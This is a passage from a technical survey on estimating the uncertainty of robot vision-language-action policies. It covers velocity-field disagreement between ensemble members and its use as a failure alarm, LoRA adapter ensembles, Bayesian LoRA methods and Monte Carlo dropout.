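The bound is only approximate, because a few members stand in for all plausible weights, and it can be very loose. If one member's actions are normally distributed around −1 and the other's around +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence between them is $2^2/(2 \times 0.1^2) = 200$ in natural-logarithm units, or 289 bits. Averaging over all four ordered pairs, two of which compare a member with itself, gives a bound of 144 bits. The mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two members. VFD should therefore not be read as a number of bits. The lack of an upper limit may even help with ranking, since the score keeps rising as the members move further apart.

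**Replacing densities with velocities.** The usual way to compute a KL divergence between two flow-matching policies requires chunk probabilities, which are too expensive to calculate. The main theorem avoids this step. For two flow-matching distributions with ideal velocity fields $u^1_s$ and $u^2_s$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^1\,\|\,p^2\big) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p^1_s}\Big[\big\|u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s)\big\|^2\Big]\,ds$$

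The proof follows the divergence from pure noise ($s = 0$) to the finished chunk ($s = 1$). Both policies start from the same noise distribution, so the divergence is zero at first, and its final value is the sum of its growth along the way. Probability moves with the velocity and none of it is lost. From this, one can show that the growth rate is

$$\frac{d}{ds}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^1_s\,\|\,p^2_s\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^1_s}\Big[\big(u^1_s(x) - u^2_s(x)\big)^\top\big(\nabla \log p^1_s(x) - \nabla \log p^2_s(x)\big)\Big]$$

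The gradients still involve densities. But flow matching mixes noise and data along straight lines, and for such mixtures a classical result called Tweedie's formula expresses the gradient through the velocity:

$$\nabla \log p_s(x) = \frac{s\,u_s(x) - x}{1 - s}$$

When we subtract the second policy's expression from the first's, $x$ cancels, leaving $\frac{s}{1-s}(u^1_s - u^2_s)$. Substituting this into the growth rate turns the product into a squared difference with weight $s/(1-s)$, as in the theorem.

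The weight is zero at the start, where both policies have the same noise distribution regardless of their velocities. It rises towards the end, where little noise is left to obscure a difference between them.

A trained network only approximates an ideal velocity field, so for real policies the formula is a well-motivated score rather than an exact divergence. In June, Römer and colleagues stated the theorem directly for the learned fields. In October, they more carefully stated it for ideal fields and then applied the same formula to trained networks.

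**The estimator.** In practice, the integral becomes a sum over the $N$ steps that the policy takes to produce a chunk, and the expectation becomes an average over $B$ noise samples:

$$\mathrm{VFD}(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)NB}\sum_{i \neq j}\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\Big\|v^i_{s_\ell}\big(x^{(i,b)}_{s_\ell}\big) - v^j_{s_\ell}\big(x^{(i,b)}_{s_\ell}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $v^i$ is the learned velocity field of member $i$, and $x^{(i,b)}$ is that member's path from noise sample $b$. At every step, members $i$ and $j$ both compute a velocity at the same point, and the squared difference is added to the sum. The point then moves with member $i$'s velocity alone. The same comparison is made along member $j$'s paths, where the point moves with member $j$'s velocity.

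Take a policy with only two steps, at $s = 0$ and $s = 0.5$. The weights are $0/1 = 0$ and $0.5/0.5 = 1$. If the squared velocity differences are 4 and 0.5, the result is

$$\frac{0 \times 4 + 1 \times 0.5}{2} = 0.25$$

The difference of 4 contributes nothing because it occurs in pure noise. If the other member's path gives the same value, the VFD score is 0.25.

With ten steps, the weight is 0.11 at $s = 0.1$, 1 at $s = 0.5$ and 9 at $s = 0.9$. If the squared differences were the same at every step, the last step would contribute 47% of the score. In the example with two normal distributions, the true divergence is 200, but a ten-step sum gives about 155, of which 110 comes from the last step. Changing the number of steps changes the scale of the score, so an alarm threshold set with ten steps may be wrong for a policy that uses five.

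Even with the same noise, two similar members can produce finished chunks that end up on opposite sides of the bottle. VFD avoids this by always comparing the members at the same point on one path, so a slight difference in velocity cannot grow into two different routes.

Römer and colleagues checked the VFD score on a small problem with a known answer. The data always had two equally likely groups of outputs, and the 4,000 training inputs lay in a ring. With five ensemble members, VFD was low within the ring and high away from it, much like the models' true error. The two groups alone did not raise the score, which is desirable in a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

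### How well VFD ranks tasks

Römer and colleagues' main test was whether a policy succeeds less often on tasks where its members disagree more. They fine-tuned two copies of SmolVLA on the thirty tasks in LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites and three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, then added five randomly chosen LIBERO-10 demonstrations in each of fifteen rounds. After each round, they scored disagreement on the starting scenes of every LIBERO-10 task, averaged the scores for each task, and compared the resulting ranking with the success rates from 30 rollouts per task.

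The table gives the rank correlation between disagreement and failure. A value of 1 means success falls with every rise in disagreement, and 0 means no relation. The results for X-VLA and FastWAM come from the October study by Römer and colleagues.

| Policy | Parameters | VFD | Generative uncertainty | Distance between independent chunks | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 550 million | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
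| X-VLA | 900 million | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM | 6 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.29 |

Generative uncertainty gives both policies the same noise and sums the logarithms of the variances between their actions. VFD and the distance between independently generated chunks use the same two policies, so these three columns differ only in the measure of disagreement. Using the same noise for both policies works better than using independent noise, and comparing velocities works better than comparing finished actions. ACE, the entropy of one policy's action samples, needs no second policy but does much worse.

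Most of the evidence on VFD comes from SmolVLA, which has well under a billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as OpenVLA. X-VLA also has fewer than a billion. The only really large policy in the table is FastWAM, a world-action model built on a video generator and trained to predict future images along with actions. The correlation is lowest for FastWAM and varies a good deal between its three training runs (a standard deviation of 0.17). Because the three policies differ in design as well as size, we can't conclude from them that VFD gets worse with scale, but they give us little reason to be confident that the SmolVLA result carries over to a VLA with seven billion parameters.

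Keller and colleagues repeated the SmolVLA experiment in October with the original code and newly trained policies. They measured a correlation of 0.75 for VFD, averaged over two stages of training, and the competing scores ranked in the same order as before. The result seems solid for differences between tasks, although VFD was weak at ranking the starting scenes within a single task.

The correlation for SmolVLA stayed about the same with two, three or four ensemble members, so Römer and colleagues used two in the rest of their June experiments. However, this test understates the benefit of more members, because averaging over all the starting scenes of a task removes much of the noise in a two-member estimate. An alarm has to work on single scenes, where the number of members did matter.

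### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

If disagreement marks gaps in the training data, it should also help decide where new data are needed. Römer and colleagues built SAVE on this idea. The procedure selects tasks at random, favoring those with high scores, then requests a demonstration from the selected task's most uncertain starting scene. After 75 requests in LIBERO-10, SmolVLA succeeded in 67% of rollouts with VFD, 64% with generative uncertainty and 55% with random choice.

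When Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment, VFD again beat random choice but not generative uncertainty. They measured 62% for VFD, 64% for generative uncertainty and 55% for random choice. With three training runs per method, differences of two or three points mean little. The best evidence that VFD is better than generative uncertainty comes from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The policy there was small enough for Römer and colleagues to do ten paired runs, and VFD led to higher success in nine.

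On three tasks with a real robot arm, VFD reached an average success rate of 47% after 150 demonstrations, eight points higher than random choice, the next-best method. Random choice beat both generative uncertainty and a method that picks the most visually varied scenes.

### The Laplace approximation as a source of members

The Laplace approximation can produce an ensemble from one trained network, without any further training. It measures how sharply the training loss rises when each weight changes. It then models the weights with a normal distribution centered on their trained values, with a wider spread for weights that hardly affect the loss. Sampling from this distribution gives any number of ensemble members.

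A Laplace approximation over all of SmolVLA's weights is intractable, so Römer and colleagues applied it only to the last layer, which turns the action head's internal values into velocities, and ignored interactions between weights. It still took about five hours per checkpoint on an RTX 4090, whereas fine-tuning the second member for another round took 30 minutes. Because of the computing time, they could compare the two methods for only the first five rounds. In those rounds, VFD between two fine-tuned members tracked task success much more closely than VFD between the policy and a sample from the Laplace approximation.

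The comparison should not rely too heavily on the five hours. For a linear layer trained with squared error, the curvature for each weight is proportional to the average square of the input it multiplies. One pass over the training data supplies all these inputs, so software written to compute the curvature should be faster. The 30 minutes also exclude the second member's first 30,000 updates, which took Keller and colleagues about four GPU-hours.

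The poor ranking is the more serious objection. A plausible reason is that members that differ only in the last layer, like separate action heads on a shared backbone, cannot disagree about what the image shows.

### VFD as a failure alarm

In June, Römer and colleagues also tested VFD as a failure alarm. They ran the final SmolVLA policy 30 times on each LIBERO-10 task, computed a score at every policy call, and set the thresholds from ten successful rollouts per task. VFD detected 79% of the failures, with an overall accuracy of 67%. In detected failures, the first alarm came on average after 40% of the maximum rollout length.

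Those numbers imply many false alarms. The policy succeeded in about 67% of its rollouts. If accuracy means the share of verdicts that were correct, the alarm must have sounded in about 39% of the successful rollouts. If it means balanced accuracy, the figure is 45%. The thresholds were meant to allow a false-alarm rate between 1% and 10%.

The October study by Römer and colleagues is larger and uses a simpler threshold, the 90% quantile of the highest scores in successful rollouts. In simulation, they used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, background, object layout and other conditions of the LIBERO tasks. They calibrated on 20 successful rollouts per task without these changes and tested on 1,800 with them. On the real arm, they calibrated on ten successes per task and tested on 152 rollouts with unfamiliar objects in the background. Both experiments used SmolVLA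 as the policy.

| Alarm | Failures caught, LIBERO-Plus | False alarms, LIBERO-Plus | Failures caught, real arm | False alarms, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD, two members | 92% | 34% | 60% | 13% |
| ACE | 75% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| STAC | 65% | 25% | 4% | 17% |
| logpZO | 99% | 63% | 90% | 51% |
| RND-OE | 99% | 65% | 98% | 60% |

STAC compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time and treats inconsistency as a warning. The last two methods measure how unfamiliar the observation is to the policy. They catch nearly every failure but also stop at least half of successful rollouts, because a new background object looks unfamiliar whether or not it disturbs the task. VFD better distinguishes harmless novelty from harmful novelty. Its balanced accuracy is 0.79 in LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on the real arm, the highest of the five methods in both settings.

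ACE, which doesn't need a second policy, scores only 0.54 on the real arm, little better than guessing. It reaches 0.75 in LIBERO-Plus, so the simulation results alone could make an ensemble seem hardly worthwhile.

VFD's balanced accuracy on the real arm varied widely between tasks. It was 0.78 for placing a bowl on a plate and 0.81 for stacking bowls, but only 0.60 for putting a Lego brick into a drawer and closing it. In the drawer task, VFD caught 30% of the failures, and logpZO had a higher balanced accuracy of 0.71. VFD's alarms on the real arm also came later, on average about halfway through the duration of the longest rollout, compared with 14% for logpZO.

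VFD did worst on Push-T, where the test scenes came from the same conditions as the training data. It caught 38% of the failures there, for a balanced accuracy of 0.64, which was still better than the other methods. This weaker result fits the idea that disagreement is most useful when something about the scene is new.

### What a score costs

The June version of VFD requires many evaluations of the velocity field. It follows paths led by each of the two members, with five noise samples per member and ten steps per path. At every point, both members compute a velocity:

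$$2 \text{ leading members} \times 5 \text{ samples} \times 10 \text{ steps} \times 2 \text{ velocities} = 200$$

An ordinary SmolVLA call needs ten evaluations. The GPU can process the five samples as one batch, which leaves 40 batched evaluations. This falls to 20 if the software also combines the paths of the two members. Each member also has to process the images and the instruction with its own weights.

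Römer and colleagues reduced this work considerably for the alarm. They follow only the paths of the policy that controls the robot, which computes at least one path anyway, and evaluate the other members at only a few points. The table gives their results for SmolVLA on the real arm, with times measured on an RTX 5090. One call takes 170 ms without any uncertainty score.

| Members | Steps compared | Noise samples | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time |
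|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 421 ms |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 259 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 219 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 202 ms |

Comparing the members only at step $s = 0.8$ barely reduces accuracy, as one might expect, since the formula gives most of its weight to late steps. Going from two members to four raises balanced accuracy by five points, so two members are not always enough. The arm executes 15 actions per call at 15 Hz, so it replans every second, and even the four-member version runs within that time.

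By these timings, adding a second member is more practical for small policies with slow action heads. Processing the images and the instruction takes SmolVLA only about 25 ms of the 170 ms, so repeating that part for a second member adds little time. In π0, by the timings in *vla.cpp*, everything before the action head takes about three quarters of a call, so a second member on the same GPU would add at least that much time, even if the two were compared at only one step. Small policies also save memory, since a second SmolVLA adds only about 1.1 GB of weights, compared with 14 GB for a second OpenVLA.

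Keller and colleagues needed 4.7 seconds per starting scene, far longer than 259 ms, but their timing is a poor guide to the delay on a robot. It comes from the job logs of their experiments, which ran on an RTX 3090 or an A100. A job's total time can include loading two policies and preparing the scenes, and researchers have no reason to optimise a calculation that runs offline. They also used the full version of the score, with paths from both members. At the speeds measured on the RTX 5090, that version would take roughly 0.6 seconds (40 evaluations of 14 ms each, plus two times 25 ms for the images and instruction). The job time is a fair guide to the computing time a research study needs. It is more useful for comparing methods within that study, where generative uncertainty took 13.8 minutes for the same 500 scenes, about a third as long as VFD.

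Whenever the policy learns from new demonstrations, every other ensemble member needs the same training, or the score will partly measure the difference between an old policy and a new one. Keller and colleagues spent 34.8 minutes per round updating one extra SmolVLA, on top of the initial four GPU-hours. A policy ten times the size would take much longer.

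## Can small trained adapters replace separate copies of the policy?

Each member of an ensemble of separately fine-tuned policies needs its own full copy of the weights, even though all members start from the same pretrained weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes one shared copy of the pretrained weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter, for each member.

### How large is an adapter?

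For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$, so the correction can change the layer's output in at most $r$ directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters. An adapter of rank 32 adds $32 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 262{,}144$, or 1.6%.

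In *OpenVLA* (2024), rank-32 adapters on all linear layers of the OpenVLA policy, a complete VLA, have 97.6 million parameters, compared with 7.19 billion for full fine-tuning. At two bytes per parameter, one set of adapters takes 0.2 GB. Five sets and the shared base take 15.4 GB, while five full copies take 71.9 GB. The policy used 16.8 GB when running, so a five-member version with adapters should fit on a 24 GB RTX 4090, with about 6 GB left for the larger batch.

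The adapters performed almost as well as full fine-tuning. On a real robot arm, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.2% of rollouts with adapters and 69.7% with full fine-tuning, but each figure comes from only 33 rollouts and has a standard error of more than seven percentage points.

Adapters also reduce training time, though by less than they reduce storage. On eight H100s, *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) measured 225 training samples per second for OpenVLA with adapters and 157 with full fine-tuning, a factor of 1.4. Each training step runs the network forward, passes the error back through its layers, and computes a gradient for every weight. These three parts take roughly equal compute, and adapters remove most of the last one, which limits the speed-up to about 1.5. The memory needed for training falls further, from 163 GB to 60 GB in *OpenVLA*, so a single A100 can train an adapter in 10 to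 15 hours. Five adapters would take 50 to 75 GPU-hours.

### Making the members differ

Training normally starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Every new member therefore computes exactly the same function as the pretrained policy, whatever its $A$. The random numbers matter from the first update. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights, apart from the scaling factor, by

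$$\Delta W = -\eta\, G A^\top A$$

Full fine-tuning would change the weights by $-\eta G$. The adapter's factor $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of that update that lies in the $r$ input directions spanned by the rows of $A$. Two random sets of 32 directions barely overlap in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so two ensemble members learn from the same demonstrations through different features of the input.

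The order of the training data also makes members differ. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, varied the two sources of difference separately for five adapters on LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Varying either one made the ensemble better than a single adapter, and the data order contributed more. Varying both takes no extra computation.

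Engineers can also give each member a different sample of the demonstrations. Drawing 50 times with replacement from 50 demonstrations gives a member about 32 different ones. The draws should be whole demonstrations, because neighbouring frames of one recording are almost identical. Resampling increases the spread between members, but each member then learns from less data, which is a serious drawback when demonstrations are scarce.

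Regularisation can remove the spread among ensemble members. Wang and colleagues found that stopping training early, or penalising outputs that differ from the pretrained model's, could eliminate the ensemble's benefit, since both keep all members close to the same starting point. Weight decay on $B$ reduced the benefit least, even at ten thousand times the usual strength or more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models (which predict how much people will like an answer), instead pulls each member towards its own random starting weights to preserve their differences.

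### Several adapters in one batch

When a robot uses only one adapter, the software can add $BA$ to $W_0$ in advance, and the adapter then takes no extra time. Doing this for five members would create five full matrices again. To keep the base shared, the software has to compute the two parts separately:

$$h_k = W_0 x_k + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_k(A_k x_k)$$

The software stacks the inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ into one batch and multiplies them all by $W_0$, which the GPU reads once. Each member's input also passes through its own $A_k$, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 32, and its own $B_k$, which expands them back to 4,096. The software then adds the two results for each member.

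The members receive the same image, but they can share the result of $W_0x$ only at the first adapted layer, because their inputs to later layers differ. The totals for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in a later layer are as follows.

| | One model | Five adapters on a shared matrix | Five full matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 16.8 million | 18.1 million | 83.9 million |
| Multiplications per token, all members | 16.8 million | 85.2 million | 83.9 million |

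Five adapters need 8% more storage than one model but about five times as much arithmetic, slightly more than five full copies would need. They save time only in stages where reading the weights is the bottleneck. Based on the stage times that Jung and colleagues measured for OpenVLA on an RTX 4090, a batch of five members should take at least 450 ms (80 ms for the vision encoder, 218 ms for the prefix and 150 ms for the rest), compared with about 1,050 ms for five separate calls. The adapters' small extra multiplications also need their own GPU operations, which could add noticeable time in a policy like SmolVLA, where the GPU already waits for the CPU to launch operations.

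Running the members one after another is simpler. Wang and colleagues load the base model once and then swap the adapters. Swapping in a 30 MB adapter takes 0.1 seconds, compared with 6 seconds to load the 25 GB model. A robot would have to keep all its adapters in GPU memory, because some policies complete a whole call in less than 0.1 seconds.

### Throughout the network or only in the action head?

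If only the action head has adapters, all members share one run of the vision encoder and the language model. In a flow-matching policy such as π0.5, running five members in a batch would then take little longer than running one.

A policy adapted only in this part often performs poorly. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) fine-tuned π0 for four assembly tasks on a real arm, with 200 demonstrations per task, and ran each version 80 times. They measured task progress, the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The table shows their results alongside those from *OpenVLA* and *VLAFlow*.

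| Policy and measure | Trained parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0, task progress | Action head only, all its weights | 0.15 |
| | Adapters, vision encoder frozen | 0.14 |
| | Adapters, including the vision encoder | 0.43 |
| | Adapters, vision encoder fully trained | 0.74 |
| | Everything | 0.76 |
| OpenVLA, success on a real arm | Last layer and token embeddings only | 30% |
| | Everything except the vision encoder | 47% |
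| | Adapters on all linear layers | 68% |
| | Everything | 70% |
| MindPI, success in LIBERO | Adapters in the action head, 104 million parameters | 79% |
| | Adapters in the vision-language model, 47 million parameters | 96% |

The results for π0 and OpenVLA conflict on whether adapters are enough for the vision encoder. Ferchau and colleagues suggest that the change from the pretraining images to their workspace was too complex for a low-rank correction. However, they used the same learning rate for every version, and adapters often need a higher one than full fine-tuning, so the learning rate may explain some of the gap.

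If each member needs its own vision encoder, the memory saving shrinks. The π0 version that reached 0.74 trained 496 million parameters, about 415 million of them in the vision encoder. At two bytes per parameter, five such members would take about 10.6 GB, compared with 7.4 GB for five members with adapters alone and 32.4 GB for five full copies.

Fine-tuning the whole policy once, freezing it, and then training several action-head adapters could avoid the poor performance. The frozen policy would control the robot, and the adapters would only compute the uncertainty score. *RewardUQ* gives this idea some support. Its ensembles of small heads on a frozen language model did much better when the model had already been tuned to score answers. On a general-purpose model, they did worse than ensembles of LoRA adapters. But a policy that already fits the demonstrations produces small gradients,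 so adapters that start at zero may hardly change. Their training would need another source of variation, such as different samples of the demonstrations.

When ensemble members share a prefix, their disagreement cannot measure uncertainty about what the cameras show. If the vision encoder represents a drinking glass as bare table, all five members may output the same path through the glass. Adapters in the vision encoder could make each member represent the glass differently, but nearly the whole policy would then have to run five times.

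### Can adapters on one frozen base disagree enough?

Even adapters throughout the network correct the same frozen weights, so all five members may share an error from pretraining.

Language-model results suggest that adapters trained on the same data can agree on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained five adapters on 411 science and mathematics questions with four options each. The ensemble answered 41% of the test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.40. If that error was all overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 81%. Its average confidence in wrong answers was then at least 68%, even if it was completely confident in every correct one. An average that high requires most of the five adapters to favour the same wrong answer. Very strong weight decay prevented the most extreme errors here, but ensembling alone did not.

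Larger training sets gave better results. With 8,741 questions on everyday knowledge, the ensemble reached 83% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.06. An ensemble that varied only the last layer had the same calibration error but only 52% accuracy, which is another reason to prefer adapters that also modify earlier layers.

The same study tested whether low confidence can identify questions from an unfamiliar subject. In some of these tests, the AUROC was around or below 0.5 for both single adapters and ensembles. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to answer the unfamiliar questions too, so there was little to detect. This is plausible, since the models' accuracy on those questions rose during training. For a robot, failing to flag a new scene is only a problem if the robot then fails at its task, which these tests did not measure.

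A low-rank adapter can reproduce only part of the change that full fine-tuning makes to a policy's weights. Ferchau and colleagues measured this for π0 by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and approximating the difference with low-rank matrices. In the feedforward layers of the vision-language model, the best rank-32 matrix captured only about 37% of the difference (measured by the sum of squares), and capturing 95% required an average rank of 1,402. Because rank-32 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning, the researchers suggest that the rest may be noise that does not affect the task. That noise could still be useful in an ensemble, because fully fine-tuned members can differ in weight directions that have no effect in familiar scenes but change the action in unfamiliar ones. A rank-32 adapter has far fewer of these directions.

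Adapters share their pretraining, but so do fully fine-tuned ensemble members, and the two-member ensembles of Römer and colleagues still gave a useful alarm. In Lee and Har's tests, even random, untrained low-rank changes to a single policy gave a better failure score than action sampling did, so low rank alone does not make disagreement uninformative.

Adapter settings probably matter a great deal. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural image segmentation, notes that they strongly affect the quality of LoRA ensembles but that researchers have explored them little. A rank that is high enough for good actions may not be the best one for estimating uncertainty from disagreement, so an engineer who chooses the smallest rank that preserves the success rate might make the uncertainty estimate worse without noticing.

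### Learning a distribution instead of training five adapters

Bayesian LoRA methods train one adapter and learn a distribution of plausible values for its weights. Sampling from this distribution produces as many ensemble members as needed. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on language and vision-language models with up to 14 billion parameters.

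BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$. Each member draws its own random numbers $\epsilon$, multiplies them entry by entry with the standard deviations, and uses the weights

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon)$$

Training rewards a good fit to the data and penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal. An entry that the data determine precisely should therefore have a small standard deviation, and one that hardly matters should have a large one. The effect of the noise can depend on any feature of the input, but it changes the layer's output only within the $r$ directions that $B$ provides.

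ScalaBL places random scaling factors between $B$ and $A$, one for each of the $r$ directions. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) starts from a finished adapter and adds noise of a single strength to its weights. A binary search finds the strongest noise that keeps the change in performance on a set of familiar examples within a chosen tolerance. For a rank-32 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the methods compare as follows.

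| Method | Adapter parameters to store | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate adapters | 1,310,720 | 5 |
| BLoB | 393,216 | 1 |
| ScalaBL | 262,208 | 1 |
| TFB | 262,144, plus one noise strength for the whole network | 1, then a search |

These differences in storage are negligible next to a base matrix with 16.8 million parameters. The main saving is in training runs. None of the methods reduces the computation needed for inference, because each of the ten samples that Samplawski and colleagues draw needs a full pass through the network. They ran the samples one after another, which kept peak memory about the same as for a single adapter, but every sampling method was much slower and none was clearly faster than the others. A Laplace approximation over the adapter weights worked inconsistently and needed far more memory as models grew.

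Fine-tuning a single adapter can make a model badly overconfident, which leaves room for these methods to help. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%, while the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer rose from 1.7 to 4.8. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct answer fell from 17% to 0.9%.

BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB often did better than separately trained adapters. Their advantage over a single ordinary adapter was clearest with little training data and disappeared as the training set grew. When the researchers added strong noise to medical images, a single adapter still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the Bayesian methods gave answers with much lower confidence.

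Temperature scaling is a much simpler method that divides a model's output scores by one number, fitted on held-out examples, before converting them to probabilities. In the same tests, it was competitive with BLoB and TFB on familiar questions and also did well on the noisy images. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that it is probably the more straightforward choice for anyone who mainly wants calibrated probabilities.

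The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage in choosing new training data. Training started with ten labelled examples and added ten per round. All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation gave the correct answers higher probability than a single adapter did. ScalaBL was especially strong, and separately trained adapters and TFB also did well.

### What carries over to robots

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a LoRA ensemble as a failure detector for a VLA or another large robot policy, so there are apparently no measurements of its latency, AUROC or false-alarm rate in that role. Lee and Har write that low-rank Bayesian methods have received limited attention for VLAs with continuous actions.

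The storage figures come from OpenVLA itself, so they apply directly. Each member would also still need nearly a full pass, since this follows from the arithmetic. Different initialisations and data orders will probably produce some disagreement in a VLA too, and strong regularisation will probably reduce it. The advantage with small training sets is encouraging because robots often learn a new task from a few dozen demonstrations. But each demonstration contains many similar frames, so it is unclear what size of language dataset is comparable.

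The accuracy and calibration figures do not apply to robot policies because they come from multiple-choice questions, where a model chooses once among a few options. A robot makes many decisions in a row, and a small error can put it in a scene that no demonstration covers. Temperature scaling has no direct counterpart in regression or flow-matching policies, which do not output probabilities, so there are fewer alternatives to an ensemble of adapters for these policies. TFB would need a different measure of performance, such as the error in predicting held-out demonstrations.

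Averaging five members' answers to a question can correct one member's mistake, but this benefit does not carry over to robot actions. If some members pass a bottle on the left and others on the right, a robot that follows the average action hits it. One member should therefore control the robot, while the others contribute only to the uncertainty score.

Adapters would also make an ensemble easier to update when the policy learns from new demonstrations. Updating separate adapters takes less memory than updating full copies of the policy but still requires one training run per ensemble member, while BLoB or ScalaBL would require only one run in total.

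Researchers could test this directly by repeating the alarm experiments of Römer and colleagues with adapters in place of full copies, once with adapters throughout the network and once with adapters only in the action head. The test would not be hard to set up, because velocity-field disagreement needs only two velocity fields for the same observation, and two adapters on a frozen SmolVLA provide them. The difference in balanced accuracy would show how much disagreement the frozen base suppresses.

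## Can dropout be switched on in a policy that was not trained with it?

Every LoRA ensemble needs at least one training run, but Monte Carlo dropout seems to need none. It makes ensemble members from a single trained network by switching off a different random set of units in each forward pass, so engineers could in principle add it to a downloaded VLA with a few lines of code.

### From a training method to an uncertainty estimate

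Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the software multiplies a layer's activations $z$ by a random mask $m$ of zeros and ones. Each unit drops out with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and most software divides the surviving values by $1-p$ to keep the average the same:

$$z' = \frac{z \odot m}{1-p}, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

Dropout uses random masks to switch off some of a network's units during training, so that units cannot rely on particular other units being present. After training, the masks normally stay off. Monte Carlo dropout leaves them on and runs the network $K$ times on the same input, with new masks each time. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes each pass as one sample from an approximate posterior, which is an estimate of how plausible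 different weights are given the training data.

The justification comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Nobody can compute the true posterior of a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as possible. Here, $q$ consists of trained weight matrices with randomly deleted columns, which is what dropout produces. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, write the quantity to minimise, for $N$ training examples, as

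$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, W) + \frac{1}{N}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big), \qquad W \sim q$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss with the masks on. The other term penalises distance from a prior $p(W)$, and for a layer with trained weights $M$ and $d$ inputs it is proportional to

$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\,\|M\|^2 - d\,H(p)$$

where $l$ sets the width of the prior and $H(p)$ is the entropy of one mask entry. The part with $\|M\|^2$ is weight decay. The entropy part does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect while $p$ is fixed. Anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is therefore already fitting $q$. A network trained without dropout has minimised a different loss, and the argument does not cover it.

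### Why the spread need not shrink with more data

Consider a network with one weight, $w = 1$, an input $x = 2$ and a dropout rate of 0.1. In 90% of passes the output is 2/0.9 = 2.22, and in the other 10% it is 0. The mean is 2 and the variance is

$$(wx)^2\,\frac{p}{1-p} = 4 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.44$$

This formula does not include the number of training examples, so the variance is 0.44 whether the weight was learned from ten examples or ten million. In ordinary Bayesian regression with a flat prior, if all $N$ examples had $x = 2$ and noise with a variance of 1, the prediction's variance would be $1/N$, which is 0.1 after ten examples and 0.0001 after 10,000.

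Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a more general result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every example in a dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because the average loss has the same minimum and the dropout rate is a fixed setting. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived. More data do change the distribution if weight decay is divided by $N$, as in the variational formula. But the weaker decay allows larger weights, which increase the variance in the one-weight network.

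This objection applies more to the size of the spread than to how it ranks inputs. Training with masks penalises spread on the training inputs, so outputs can become steady in familiar scenes and stay unsteady elsewhere, which would be enough for an alarm. However, the spread also depends on things other than familiarity. In the example, the variance is 1.78 with $x = 4$ instead of 2, even if the training set contains more examples near 4. Keller and colleagues include Monte Carlo dropout among the methods whose spread can follow noise in the data more closely than missing data.

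Gal, Hron and Kendall agree that a fixed rate is a problem, since a network could then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking weights that it needs to fit the data. Their solution is to learn the rate during training. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient with respect to $p$, so they replace it with a smooth version:

$$\tilde z = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right)$$

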